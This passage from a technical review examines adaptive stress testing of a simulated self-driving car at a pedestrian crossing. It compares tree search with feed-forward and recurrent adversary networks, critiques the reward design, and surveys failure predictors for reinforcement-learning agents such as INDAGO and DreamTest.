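|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m | 4.91 × 10^8 | 8 × 10^5 | −131 | −71 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m | 1.85 × 10^6 | 8 × 10^5 | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 × 10^9 | 1 × 10^6 | −161 | −104 | −52 |

A reward closer to zero means a more plausible collision. The network did better in all three set-ups. (The penalty at each step was log(1 + M), so the totals can't be converted into probabilities.)

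Koren and colleagues write that the network needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did. That is true for the pedestrian at 2 metres (0.16%) and for the two pedestrians (0.06%), but not for the pedestrian at 4 metres (43%).

Koren and colleagues calculated the step counts for tree search by averaging 100 runs and multiplying by 100, to represent the number of steps needed for confidence in the result. A single run took 4.91 million steps on average for the pedestrian at 2 metres, 18,500 for the pedestrian at 4 metres and 16.1 million for two pedestrians. The network needed about a sixth as many steps as a single run for the pedestrian at 2 metres and a sixteenth as many for two pedestrians, but 43 times as many for the pedestrian at 4 metres. It is reasonable to repeat the tree search because its result depends on chance, but the result of training a network also depends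 on chance.

The comparison is also biased in the other direction. The count for tree search stops when a collision first appears in any simulated run, although the algorithm keeps searching. The network's count covers training until it converged on a solution. So the network is probably more efficient when a collision is hard to find, but these figures don't establish by how much. When a collision is easy to find, tree search finds one within the equivalent of 185 full-length rollouts, and the main benefit of training a network is that the collision it finds is more plausible.

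A year later, Koren and Kochenderfer ran both methods from the 32 cell centres of their own crosswalk test. The network found a collision from 29 of them and tree search from 21. Tree search's collisions had a better average reward, −193 against −230, but the network found the best single collision. The averages cover different sets of starting points, and tree search may have failed on the harder ones, so they don't show that it finds more plausible collisions from the same starting point.

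### Why one seed for two pedestrians hurts the search

Much of the difference in reward comes from the seeds. The most plausible collision would have almost no sensor error, because the pedestrian's movement matters far more to the outcome. The network can learn to set the errors close to zero, but tree search can only choose a seed, which sets all six of a pedestrian's disturbance numbers together.

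With independent Gaussian disturbances, the chance that all six numbers lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero is about 1 in 4 million. Even a typical draw lowers the reward by about 1.2, and these penalties add up over dozens of steps. When Koren and colleagues recalculated the rewards with the noise set to zero, tree search's reward for the pedestrian at 2 metres rose from −131 to −71, close to the network's −62.

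With two pedestrians, a single seed sets twelve numbers. If one seed in a hundred gives the first pedestrian a useful movement, and one in a hundred does so for the second, only one in 10,000 does both. The search can't combine the first pedestrian's movement from one seed with the second's from another. The chance that all twelve numbers are close to zero falls to about 1 in 15 trillion.

In the simulated paths, the car hits only the second pedestrian, so the first could have kept walking with little loss of reward. The network's solution has the first pedestrian turn slightly and then hold a steady course, whereas in tree search's solution the same pedestrian walks normally for a while and then accelerates hard towards the far side of the road. Adding the second pedestrian gave the adversary another way to cause a collision, but only the network's reward improved. Even without the noise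 penalty, it rose from −62 to −52, while tree search's fell from −71 to −104.

Using a separate seed for each pedestrian would remove the coupling, but the search would then have to choose two seeds per step instead of one.

### How two metres changed the failure

The two set-ups with one pedestrian differ only in where the pedestrian starts. From 2 metres, a pedestrian who keeps walking normally gets across safely. To cause a collision, the adversary has to turn the pedestrian towards the car. In the collision that tree search finds, the pedestrian almost stops and then veers sharply into the car. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian and say that the result gives the car's designer nothing to fix.

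When the pedestrian starts from 4 metres, they only have to keep walking to be hit. The network's reward of −1.7 means that the adversary changed almost nothing. The pedestrian takes about 1.4 seconds to walk the extra 2 metres at 1.4 metres per second, and in that time a car at its target speed of 11.17 metres per second travels 16 metres. The car is therefore much closer when the pedestrian steps into the road, and its software only starts to account for the pedestrian at that point. In this case the researchers blame the car and recommend that it check for people beyond the kerb.

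A tester who had searched only from 2 metres would have concluded that a collision takes reckless behaviour by the pedestrian. The serious fault in the software was 2 metres away, and it was the easier of the two failures to find. (Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of responsibility.)

These two searches also don't cover the initial conditions between them. Somewhere between 2 and 4 metres, the fault in the most likely collision shifts from the pedestrian to the car. To find that distance, the tester has to search again from 2.5 metres, 3 metres and so on, then repeat the series for other car speeds and distances. At 800,000 simulator steps per search, a grid with ten bins per variable would take 80 billion steps.

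What tree search learns from one start doesn't easily transfer to another, because each average in the tree describes what happened after a particular sequence of seeds from that start. If the tester replays the same seeds from 3 metres, the pedestrian will make the same movements, but the car will be somewhere else when the pedestrian reaches the road. Koren and Kochenderfer say that the feed-forward network could also be trained for only one initial condition at a time, even though its input describes the current situation and not the path that led there, which would seem to make it easier to reuse. In 2019 they replaced it with a recurrent network that takes the initial condition as an input.

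## One network trained across all initial conditions of the pedestrian crossing

The recurrent network receives eleven numbers at each time step. Six are the disturbance from the previous step, and five are the initial condition, which stays the same throughout the rollout. The network uses these to compute the next disturbance. It receives no information about where the pedestrian is now or what the car is doing.

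Koren and Kochenderfer trained one such network on the entire range of initial conditions. They drew a new initial condition at random before every training rollout, so the same weights had to produce collisions whatever the car's starting distance and speed. After training, a tester can enter any initial condition in the range and get a sequence of disturbances without running a new search.

### Why the simulator can stay closed

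A network with no view of the street can still cause a collision, because the start and the disturbances together determine everything that happens. Let s₀ be the initial condition and s₁ the complete internal state that the simulator builds from it. The car's software follows fixed rules and the disturbances account for all the randomness, so each state depends only on the previous state and disturbance:

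s₂ = f(s₁, x₁)

s₃ = f(s₂, x₂) = f(f(s₁, x₁), x₂)

In the same way, we can write every later state in terms of s₀ and the disturbances so far. The tester doesn't need to know the function f. If the simulator contained randomness outside the tester's control, such as a traffic light that changed at random, the same history could lead to several states and the argument would fail.

The network must receive the initial condition as well as the disturbance history. Suppose one pedestrian starts 2 metres away and another 6 metres away, and neither accelerates during the first ten steps. Their disturbance histories are identical, so a network without the initial condition would give the same output for both. Koren and Kochenderfer also trained networks that received only the previous disturbance, but each worked for only one initial condition.

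The history contains information that the 2018 feed-forward network lacked. The car smooths its sensor measurements with a tracker, so its response depends on past as well as present measurement errors, but the 2018 network received only current positions and velocities. It also did not receive the current time step, which determines how long the pedestrian has left to meet the car. A pedestrian who reaches a certain spot at step 10 has 40 steps left, compared with five at step 45.

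Because the network doesn't observe the simulation, it can compute all 50 disturbances before the simulation begins. AST Toolbox's *Tutorial*, the guide to a Python package for adaptive stress testing, calls a simulator that needs all its disturbances in advance "open-loop", such as one that runs from a specification file and allows no other control. However, the network can't adjust the disturbances during the simulation. If the car brakes slightly earlier than it did from similar starts in training, the pedestrian still makes the planned movements. According to AST Toolbox, a search can be faster if the simulator gives the network access to its state.

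### How the network stores the history

A feed-forward network could take the whole history as its input, but that input would grow by six numbers at every step. A recurrent network keeps a fixed set of numbers, the hidden state, and updates it at each step from the old hidden state and the new input. The hidden layer here had 64 units. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the hidden state as a learned representation of the current state of the simulation. For example, it could hold a running total of the pedestrian's accelerations, which together with the starting speed gives the present speed. The network has to learn to keep this total, or something equally useful, during training.

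Simple recurrent networks are hard to train over many steps. To learn that a disturbance at step 3 led to a collision at step 50, the training algorithm passes a correction backwards through every step in between, and each step multiplies it by some factor. Over 50 steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the correction to about half a per cent of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 makes it more than a hundred times larger.

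Long short-term memory (LSTM), the design that Koren and Kochenderfer chose, adds a memory whose contents pass from step to step almost unchanged unless the network decides to alter them. Its update has the form

new memory = (forget gate) × (old memory) + (input gate) × (new content),

where each gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its current input and hidden state. With a forget gate near 1, the correction also passes back almost unchanged.

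The network outputs a mean for each of the six disturbance numbers. As in 2018, the actual disturbance is drawn at random around those means, so the adversary can try variations.

### The 2019 test

The initial conditions came from these ranges, with every combination equally likely:

| Initial-condition variable | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's position along the road | −1 m | 1 m |
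| Pedestrian's position across the road | −6 m | −2 m |
| Car's position | −43.75 m | −26.25 m |
| Pedestrian's speed | 0 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Car's speed | 8.34 m/s | 13.96 m/s |

Each training iteration ran 1,000 rollouts of up to 50 steps and then updated the weights once, using trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far one update can change the policy. If a rollout ended without a collision, its final step received a penalty of 100,000, plus 10,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian. The penalty for each of the other steps was its Mahalanobis distance, M.

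For comparison, Koren and Kochenderfer trained a separate recurrent network from the centre of each of the 32 cells. The general network's best collision scored −100.99, and the best from the separate networks scored −114.19. The general network settled after about 100 iterations, while the separate networks were still improving after 500.

The 500 iterations are a total for all 32 networks. If the networks take turns, each has had about 16 updates by then, so it is not surprising that they were still improving. The number of simulator steps is a better measure of computation. The general network's 100 iterations of 50,000 steps add up to 5 million steps. In 2018, a search from one start took about 800,000 steps, so 32 searches would take about 26 million. On this rough estimate, the general network used a fifth as many steps as searching every cell. With three bins per variable and 243 cells,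 it would use about 3% as many, provided it needed no extra training to be reliable at that resolution.

This estimate assumes a batch of 1,000 rollouts. The paper also gives the batch size as 5 × 10⁵ steps, ten times as many as 1,000 rollouts of 50 steps can contain. If the larger number were correct, training the general network would take 50 million steps, more than the 32 separate searches. The comparison in iterations wouldn't change if all the networks used the same batch size.

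The comparison of best scores is also uneven, because the general network's best came from 100,000 random starts and the separate networks' best came from 32. Some starts need hardly any disturbance to produce a collision, and a larger sample is more likely to include one. The larger sample helps someone who wants the most likely failure anywhere in the range, but it doesn't show that the general network is better from any given start.

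### Results from the 32 cells

Koren and Kochenderfer also ran the trained general network from the same 32 centres. They then sampled starts inside each cell and kept the best result.

| Method | Average reward of collisions | Best reward | Cells with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, centres | −192.92 | −145.80 | 21 (66%) |
| Separate feed-forward networks, centres | −229.80 | −139.38 | 29 (91%) |
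| Separate recurrent networks, centres | −236.25 | −125.51 | 30 (94%) |
| General network, centres | −148.48 | −98.85 | 25 (78%) |
| General network, sampled within cells | −133.86 | −91.67 | 32 (100%) |

(The best rewards differ somewhat from those in training, probably because the table comes from running the finished networks.)

The recurrent networks trained on a single start found about as many collisions as the feed-forward networks, so closing the simulator did not noticeably reduce the number found in this test. Training one network across all starts did reduce coverage. The general network missed seven centres and the separate recurrent networks missed only two, so a collision was possible in at least five of those seven.

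Sampling within the cells gives the general network more attempts to find a collision, which may be why it appears to solve this problem. Suppose that the network has a 78% chance of causing a collision from any start. With five sampled starts per cell, the chance of at least one collision in all 32 cells is then 98%, even though the network is no better than before. This calculation is optimistic because failures to find a collision probably cluster, but it shows that finding collisions in all 32 cells is weak evidence of reliability. The paper doesn't say how many starts were sampled per cell, and the other methods were tested only from the cell centres.

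A tester who wants one example of a collision from each cell can accept this, because running a trained network takes little computation. But if the network finds no collision from a particular start, that doesn't show the car is safe there. Adding separate searches from the seven missed centres would be sensible and would still save most of the computation.

As with tree search, the general network could have a better average because it missed the hardest centres. Suppose all of its 25 successes were among the 30 centres where the separate recurrent networks succeeded, and that both methods did equally well on those 25. To bring the separate networks' average down to −236, their other five collisions would have to average about −675. That is a Mahalanobis distance of at least 13 per step, whereas a random draw from the disturbance model has an average distance of about 2.4. So the centres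 it missed may explain part of the difference, but probably not all.

The general network also found the best collision from the centres, reaching −98.85 from one of them. No separate network did better than −125.51, even though each had trained on its own centre. A separate network could have found the better collision, so its training must have stopped too early or converged on a worse solution. One possible reason is that the general network had easy starts in every batch and could learn from those collisions before it managed the harder ones. Early training from a hard start alone produces almost entirely misses.

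Repeating the experiment with several training runs would help settle this, since the paper gives one set of results per method and training depends on chance.

### Distance is only a stand-in for likelihood

All the rewards in the table are sums of Mahalanobis distances, which can rank failures wrongly because the Gaussian log-likelihood depends on the squared distance:

log p(x) = c − M²/2,

where c is a constant. One step at distance 5 costs as much as five steps at distance 1, but the five small disturbances are about 22,000 times as likely, a difference of 10 in log-likelihood.

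The reward therefore favours sudden disturbances over sustained ones. Fifty steps at distance 1 are as likely as one step at distance 7.07 and 49 at zero, but the penalty is 50 in the first case and 7.07 in the second. This encourages an adversary to leave most steps almost undisturbed and cause the collision with a few large disturbances. The most likely collision might instead involve a pedestrian who drifts gradually towards the car, or a small sensor error that persists.

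For the same reason, we can't be sure that the collision with a reward of −100.99 is more likely than the one with −114.19. If the −114.19 were spread evenly over 50 steps and the −100.99 over 25, the collision with −114.19 would be more likely by a factor of about e⁷³.

Koren and colleagues recommend a reward proportional to the log-probability when they describe the general method, but their crosswalk example still uses M. Corso and colleagues say only that the distance is "related to the log probability" of a disturbance. The code in the AST Toolbox tutorial computes M² and then takes its square root, so leaving out the square root would be enough to give the right ranking.

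The full Gaussian formula includes a constant c, which is about 2.5 with the variances from the 2018 test, so an undisturbed step would receive a positive reward. A rollout that took ten steps longer to reach a collision could therefore score up to 25 points more. The constant also changes if the tester measures in centimetres instead of metres. A penalty of M²/2 avoids both effects because it is zero for an undisturbed step.

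Discounting adds another distortion. Koren and Kochenderfer reduced the weight of rewards by 1% per step, so a disturbance at step 50 counted for 61% of the same disturbance at step 1. In their 2021 study, Koren and colleagues used no discount and defined the step reward as the log-probability. But they went back to a fixed initial condition, so their results don't show how a general network would perform with the corrected reward.

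### When some starts are more likely than others

The formal objective in the 2019 paper is to maximise the probability of the whole rollout, including its initial condition. By the rules of probability, this is the probability of the start times the probability of each disturbance that follows. In logarithms:

log P(rollout) = log p(s₀) + log p(x₁ | s₁) + … + log p(xₙ | sₙ)

As in the aircraft searches, the step rewards leave out log p(s₀). This makes no difference when the start is fixed, and *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) states the objective for that case, as the most likely sequence of disturbances from a given s₀. It also makes no difference if all starts are equally likely, because log p(s₀) is then the same for each.

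Koren and Kochenderfer drew all starts with equal probability to cover the range, but real pedestrians approach a crossing at 1.4 metres per second more often than at 0.4. Suppose their speeds follow a Gaussian with a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.25. A speed of 0.4 is then four standard deviations below the mean, which lowers log p(s₀) by 8 relative to a start at 1.4. Suppose also that the disturbances have a log-likelihood of −2 in a collision from the slow start and −8 in one from the ordinary start. The slow-start collision scores 6 higher on disturbances alone. Including the difference in log p(s₀) makes the totals −10 and −8, so the collision from the ordinary start is about seven times as likely.

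The missing term, log p(s₀), adds the same amount to every rollout from a given start, so it doesn't affect which disturbances are best from there. A tester can therefore train on equally likely starts and add the term only when comparing collisions from different starts. Drawing the training starts from the real distribution would give the network few unusual ones to train on. Adding the term makes sense only if the disturbance penalties are also in units of log-likelihood, which sums of M are not.

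### When nearby starts share a failure

The case for a general network is strongest when different starts lead to much the same encounter. A car 35 metres from the crosswalk at 11.17 metres per second arrives in about 3.1 seconds if it doesn't brake. So does a pedestrian who walks 4 metres at 1.3 metres per second, or 5 metres at 1.6. Both pedestrians meet the car with almost no disturbance. One who would arrive half a second early has to slow down a little to meet the car, and one who would arrive a full second early has to slow down more. Because the disturbances change gradually with the start, the network can interpolate between the starts it was trained on.

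Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a condition under which a failure carries over. Their adversary receives its reward at the end of the rollout, and the reward measures by how wide a margin the system broke its safety rule. The value of a start is the discounted reward that the best adversary can obtain from it. Suppose such an adversary causes a failure with margin τ from one start, and the value of another start differs by less than a small amount δ. From the other start, the adversary will then cause a failure with a margin of at least

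τ − δ/γ^T,

where γ is the discount factor and T is the length of the rollout. If this number is positive, the failure carries over.

The condition compares values rather than positions, and two starts a few centimetres apart can have very different values. A tester who knew a start's true value would already know whether a failure is possible there. But the tester has only the learned value, and Qin and colleagues subtract a further allowance for its error. For a deep network, that error generally has no known limit. The learned values are still useful for predicting where the adversary will succeed, and the tester can check these predictions in simulation.

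Qin and colleagues did this on a 10 × 10 grid in which an adversary tries to catch another agent. They trained the adversary from 100 random starts, picked a few that ended in failure, and looked for other starts with learned values close to theirs. About 97% of the starts whose values differed by at most 1 also ended in failure, as did all of those whose values differed by at most 0.01. These rates cover only starts with similar values, so they are weak evidence about unseen starts in general.

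In a driving simulator, Qin and colleagues trained an adversary to control a car driving ahead of another that used adaptive cruise control. The adversary caused collisions from new starting conditions with both larger and smaller gaps between the cars, but some failures did not carry over to any similar starting conditions. Qin and colleagues suggest this was because training had not come close enough to the best policy. Their adversary also had an easier task than the crosswalk network, because it observed both speeds and the distance at every step and could adjust to an unfamiliar start.

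### Why smoothness is not enough

Even if similar starts always behave similarly, the number of starts in a grid still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, proved that a learner can't avoid this growth in the worst case. Their learner receives a set of numbers, the context, before each rollout. The context determines the rules of that rollout, and similar contexts have similar rules. In the crosswalk test, the context would be the initial condition.

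The proof places a separate learning problem at each of many points in the range of contexts. The points are just far enough apart for each problem to have its own best action without breaking the smoothness assumption, so what the learner discovers at one point doesn't help at the others. The number of poor rollouts therefore grows at least in proportion to the number of small balls needed to cover the range. With five variables, halving the radius of the balls multiplies the number of balls needed by 32.

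The same physics and software apply from every start, so the crosswalk is not a worst case. Modi and colleagues also show that additional structure can remove the exponential growth. In their example, the rules for each context are a weighted mixture of a few basic sets of rules, and the learner knows the weights, so each rollout provides information about all contexts. A neural network also relies on structure shared across starts, but nobody has specified that structure for the crosswalk. Experiments are needed to tell whether the network has learned it, and the seven missed centres show that it has not done so completely.

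A network whose output changes smoothly with the initial condition can miss collisions. If the most likely collision requires the pedestrian to hurry from some starting points and hesitate from nearby ones, then at some points in between the network's output will make the pedestrian do neither, and the car may drive by safely.

Random sampling can also draw very few starts from a small dangerous region. Suppose a fault in the car's software appears only when each of the five initial-condition variables falls within a particular tenth of its range. This region makes up one part in 10⁵ of the whole space. In 100 iterations of 1,000 rollouts, the network trains on one start from the region on average, and there is a 37% chance that it trains on none. A single start gives the adversary only one attempt, with partly random disturbances, and the result is one of 1,000 that determine the next update.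 Training on 100 starts from the region would take about 10 million rollouts.

If the fault depends on only two of the variables, such as the car's speed and distance, the region is one hundredth of the range and receives about 1,000 training starts. So the network's chance of finding a failure depends more on how many variables matter for that failure than on how many the tester varies. The network can still find a failure in the smaller region if the disturbances it learned from surrounding starts also work there. It is most likely to miss a failure that needs disturbances that work nowhere else.

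## Predicting failure from the initial condition: a simulated car and a humanoid

The adversary in the crosswalk test chooses a disturbance at every time step. A tester can instead choose only the initial condition and leave the rest of the rollout to chance. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tested two kinds of agent this way in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018). One kind drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated humanoid and failed if the humanoid fell. The initial condition was the shape of the track for the car and the starting pose for the humanoid.

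Reinforcement learning had trained the systems in these tests, whereas in adaptive stress testing it trains the adversary.

Choosing only the initial condition makes the search much smaller, because the number of choices no longer grows with the horizon. The failures are also easier to interpret, since everything after the start happens with its natural probability and there is no need to check whether the disturbances were plausible. But the tester can't push a rollout towards failure once it has begun, so a failure that needs an unusual series of disturbances stays as rare as it is in reality.

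### The failure predictor and the search loop

Let f(x) be the probability that the agent fails when it starts from initial condition x. Because of randomness later in the rollout, two rollouts from the same start may end differently, so f(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A failure predictor is a learned function that estimates f(x) without running the simulator. It is trained on initial conditions, each paired with a record of whether the agent failed.

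The search uses the predictor as follows:

1. Draw n initial conditions at random from p(x), the distribution of starts in normal operation.
2. Calculate the predicted f(x) for each.
3. Run one rollout from the start with the highest prediction.
4. If the agent doesn't fail, draw n new starts and repeat.

Uesato and colleagues used n = 1,000 for driving and n = 10,000 for the humanoid. Such large values are practical because a prediction takes far less computation than a rollout.

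### Learning from weaker agents

Failures to learn from are hard to obtain. After 300,000 training rollouts, the humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 rollouts. Collecting 100 falls from it would take about 11 million rollouts, 37 times as many as the training itself. A tester who ran 300,000 random rollouts, as many as were used in training, would still have a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

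Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on failures of earlier versions of the same agent. An agent fails often while it is learning, and the training process can record each initial condition and its outcome, so collecting these data requires no extra rollouts.

The earlier versions fail far more often than the final one, so a predictor trained on them may badly overestimate the risk. A simple model shows why the search can still work. Suppose the failure probability is a product,

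f(x, agent) = g(x) · h(agent),

where g measures how difficult the start is and h how weak the agent is. The numbers below are invented, with h = 0.5 for an early agent and h = 0.001 for the final one.

| Starting pose | g(x) | Early agent fails | Final agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off balance, legs crossed | 0.8 | 40% | 0.08% |
| Leaning forward | 0.2 | 10% | 0.02% |
| Upright | 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.001% |

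A predictor trained only on the early agent would overestimate each of the final agent's failure probabilities by a factor of 500. It would still rank the poses correctly, and the search loop uses only the ranking.

However, the product formula can't hold exactly for a whole training run. Biagiola and Tonella (2023) point out in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* that an agent fails from most initial conditions at the beginning of training. If an early agent fails in half of all rollouts, its most dangerous start can be at most twice as dangerous as the average, because no failure probability exceeds 1. Under the product formula, the same limit would apply to the final agent, but the humanoid search found starts thousands of times as dangerous as the average.

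Starts can keep the same order of risk across versions of the agent even if the probability of failure isn't a product. For example, each start might have a fixed difficulty, with the agent likely to fall only when the difficulty exceeds its skill. The order would then be the same for every version, but a very weak agent would fall from nearly all the starts, so its failures would reveal little about which ones remain dangerous for later versions.

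### How quickly the search found failures

Uesato and colleagues tested five agents in each domain. These are the median numbers of rollouts needed to find a failure:

| Domain | Random starts | Search with the predictor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 200 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | about 3,300 |

The search could not have done much better with these values of n. If an agent fails once in 110,000 rollouts, there is about a 9% chance that rollouts from 10,000 random starts would include any failure. Even a perfect predictor, which always picked a failing start if there was one, would therefore need 11 or 12 rollouts on average. The same calculation for driving gives 1.6 rollouts. The measured medians are about three times these minimums, which suggests that the predictors ranked starts very well.

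Drawing more starts each time would lower the minimum, but it would also give the predictor more chances to overrate a harmless start. Because the loop always simulates the start with the highest prediction, a predictor that consistently overrates one kind of harmless start could make the search simulate that kind repeatedly.

As with AST, how often the search succeeds is not the agent's failure rate, which needs a separate calculation.

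### Estimating the failure rate

Uesato and colleagues estimated it by importance sampling over initial conditions alone, leaving the later randomness unchanged. (Importance sampling over whole rollouts also alters the disturbances.) Their proposal distribution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) · √f(x),

where ∝ means "in proportion to". As before, each failure counts with weight p(x)/q(x).

The square root comes from minimising the variance of the estimate. For one sampled rollout, the variance is

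Σ p(x)² f(x) / q(x) − P²,

where P is the true failure rate and the sum runs over all starts. Among all distributions q that add up to 1, the one proportional to p(x)√f(x) makes this smallest.

It is a mistake to sample in proportion to p(x)f(x), which is how often each start occurs and leads to a failure. Suppose, for example, that 1% of starts are awkward poses from which the agent falls a quarter of the time, and that it falls once in 10,000 rollouts from the other 99%. The true failure rate is then about 0.26%.

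| Sampling rule | Share of rollouts from awkward poses | Variance relative to Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| p(x), ordinary Monte Carlo | 1% | 1 |
| p(x) · √f(x) | 34% | 0.08 |
| p(x) · f(x) | 96% | 1 |

The square-root rule needs about a twelfth as many rollouts for the same precision. Sampling in proportion to p(x)f(x) gains nothing, here and whenever every start has some chance of failing. In the example, this sampling chooses ordinary poses so rarely that each fall from one has a weight of 26, and the estimate jumps whenever such a fall occurs.

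The estimator also tolerates the error in the table of poses. If the predictor overestimates every f(x) by a factor of 500, the factor cancels when q is scaled to sum to 1, and the sampling stays the same. Giving a dangerous start a value close to zero is a more serious error. The estimate will then usually be too low until that start is sampled, and far too high afterwards.

Uesato and colleagues report that their methods found failures and estimated failure rates several orders of magnitude faster than Monte Carlo testing, reducing the time needed from days to hours or minutes.

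### Whether weak and strong agents fail alike

This assumes that the final agent fails from roughly the same starts as its earlier versions. Further training might remove all the old failures and introduce a new one. For instance, a humanoid that learns to keep its balance with a quick sidestep may trip over its own feet from a pose in which earlier versions stood still. The predictor would give that pose a low score, and the search might take longer to find the failure than random testing would.

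Biagiola and Tonella give two reasons why the trained agent may not repeat a failure from the training log. The agent may have faced similar initial conditions later in training and learned to handle them. It also takes partly random actions during training to explore, and one of these may have caused the failure.

In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran the final versions of three agents from most of the initial conditions recorded in each agent's training logs. One agent parks a car, one keeps a humanoid upright, and one drives a car in the DonkeyCar simulator using camera images. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

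| Agent | Recorded failures that failed again | Recorded passes that now failed |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | about 40% | 0.5% |
| Humanoid | about 41% | 4% |
| DonkeyCar | about 62% | 6% |

For parking and the humanoid, most starts with a recorded failure did not fail again. But a start that had once caused a failure was still about ten times as likely to cause one as a start that hadn't, and almost 90 times as likely in parking. This supports the assumption well, at least for these agents. Some of the changes must be due to chance rather than learning, because each start had only one new rollout. The agents are much less reliable than the 2018 humanoid. They fail from 1.4% to 12.8% of starts, so the comparison can't show whether one-in-100,000 failures resemble earlier ones.

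Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, studied versions that differ more. They reused adversaries from earlier versions. These adversaries choose disturbances step by step, so the evidence for failure predictors is indirect. In one test, a simulated car had a blind spot that always pointed in the same direction but shrank from 30 to 6 degrees over ten versions. Reusing the adversaries sometimes cut training by more than a factor of ten.

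The next experiment used a small grid world in which each agent faced a different arrangement of walls and rewards, and the agents failed in very different ways. The same method now often needed more training than starting afresh. When the adversary could also learn to translate situations and disturbances from an old task to the new one, the method needed up to 50% less training than starting afresh. So a tester should be most careful about reusing old failures after a change that alters how the system behaves, such as retraining it from scratch with a different design.

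### Searching instead of sampling

Uesato and colleagues could select only from starts that their loop drew at random. Biagiola and Tonella replaced the random draw with a search, in a tool called INDAGO. The search begins with a start, often one that failed in training, makes small changes to it and keeps those that raise the predicted failure probability. INDAGO runs the simulator only at the end, from the start with the highest predicted probability.

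An old failure can be a useful starting point for the search even if the agent has since learned to avoid it. In one parking example, the final agent succeeds from a start that once caused a failure, but it might fail if the car initially faced the other way.

Biagiola and Tonella tested INDAGO on a parking task, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car, and found 50% more failures than with the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues. Xu and colleagues object that such counts include failures already in the training log, because a search that begins with a known failure may end with the same one. They count only new failures, whose initial conditions don't match any failure in the log.

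### DreamTest: predicting the rollout before the outcome

The predictors described so far learn from one bit per rollout, whether the agent failed. A training log often also contains the agent's observations, actions and rewards at every step. Xu and colleagues' predictor, DreamTest, uses these to learn a world model, a neural network that predicts how a situation develops from one step to the next.

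DreamTest converts an initial condition into a starting hidden state. At each step, it predicts the agent's action and updates the hidden state, drawing part of the new state at random, so the same start can lead to different imagined rollouts. It also predicts the probability that the rollout ends at that step and, if it does, the probability that it ends in failure. DreamTest does this without running the simulator or the agent's own software.

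The score of an imagined rollout is

Σ (probability of ending at step t) · (predicted failure at step t).

Suppose an imagined rollout has three steps. It ends at the first with probability 0.10, at the second with 0.45 and at the third with 0.45, and the failure predictions at those steps are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The score is 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.18 = 0.56. DreamTest averages this score over several imagined rollouts.

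To check whether imagining the rollout was worth the effort, Xu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same model's representation of the initial condition. Accuracy fell by more than half for DonkeyCar and by about a fifth for parking, but hardly at all for the humanoid. They suggest that the humanoid's starting pose largely determines whether it falls, while a car's failure depends on what happens during the rollout. This may also partly explain why a direct predictor worked so well for the humanoid in 2018.

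### Prediction inside and outside the training distribution

Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with five predictors that use only the initial condition. Their main measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when most of the top-ranked starts fail. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and equals the failure rate for a random one. A second measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a failing start ranks above a passing one, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

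| Initial conditions | Precision–recall, DreamTest | Precision–recall, best other predictor | ROC, DreamTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, as in training | 0.120 | 0.061 | 0.82 |
| Parking, new target slots | 0.067 | 0.058 | 0.63 |
| Parking, starting positions beyond the usual range | 0.203 | 0.083 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid, as in training | 0.198 | 0.177 | 0.80 |
| Humanoid, 20% most unusual torso heights | 0.298 | 0.231 | 0.78 |
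| Humanoid, 5% most unusual torso heights | 0.327 | 0.303 | 0.77 |
| DonkeyCar, as in training | 0.422 | 0.304 | 0.83 |
| DonkeyCar, 20% most curved roads | 0.475 | 0.329 | 0.75 |

DreamTest has the highest precision–recall score in every row, although its lead over the best other predictor is not statistically significant for the humanoid on its training distribution, the 5% most unusual torso heights or the new parking slots. The scores are mostly higher outside the training distribution, but difficult starts usually lead to more failures, which raises the precision–recall score even if prediction is no easier. The ROC measure doesn't depend on the failure rate, and it falls in all five cases. The drop is largest for new parking slots, where DreamTest is only modestly better than guessing.

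The humanoid and DonkeyCar sets are also a fairly mild test of generalisation. Xu and colleagues made them by sampling random initial conditions and keeping the most extreme, so the examples are difficult but of a familiar kind. The new parking slots are closer to what a tester would face after a real change in operating conditions.

### New failures and their diversity

For the search itself, each method proposed 50 initial conditions, and Xu and colleagues ran one rollout from each. The table shows the average number of new failures found with the combined predictions of ten models. "Ranking" means scoring 3,000 random initial conditions and simulating the top ones, much as in 2018.

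| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest with ranking | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| INDAGO's classifier with ranking | 2.7 | 14.3 | 6.4 |
| DreamTest with its best search | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best combination without DreamTest | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The comparison under ranking is the clearest because only the predictor differs. DreamTest finds 1.5 to 2.4 times as many new failures as the classifier. Its advantage over the best other combination is smaller and, for the humanoid, not statistically significant.

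Random testing found less than one new failure in 50 rollouts for parking and DonkeyCar. The DonkeyCar result is odd because an agent that fails on 12.8% of the roads in its log should fail about six times in 50, unless the newly generated roads were easier. Until this is explained, the DonkeyCar figures are better for comparing predictors than for judging how much any of them improves on random testing.

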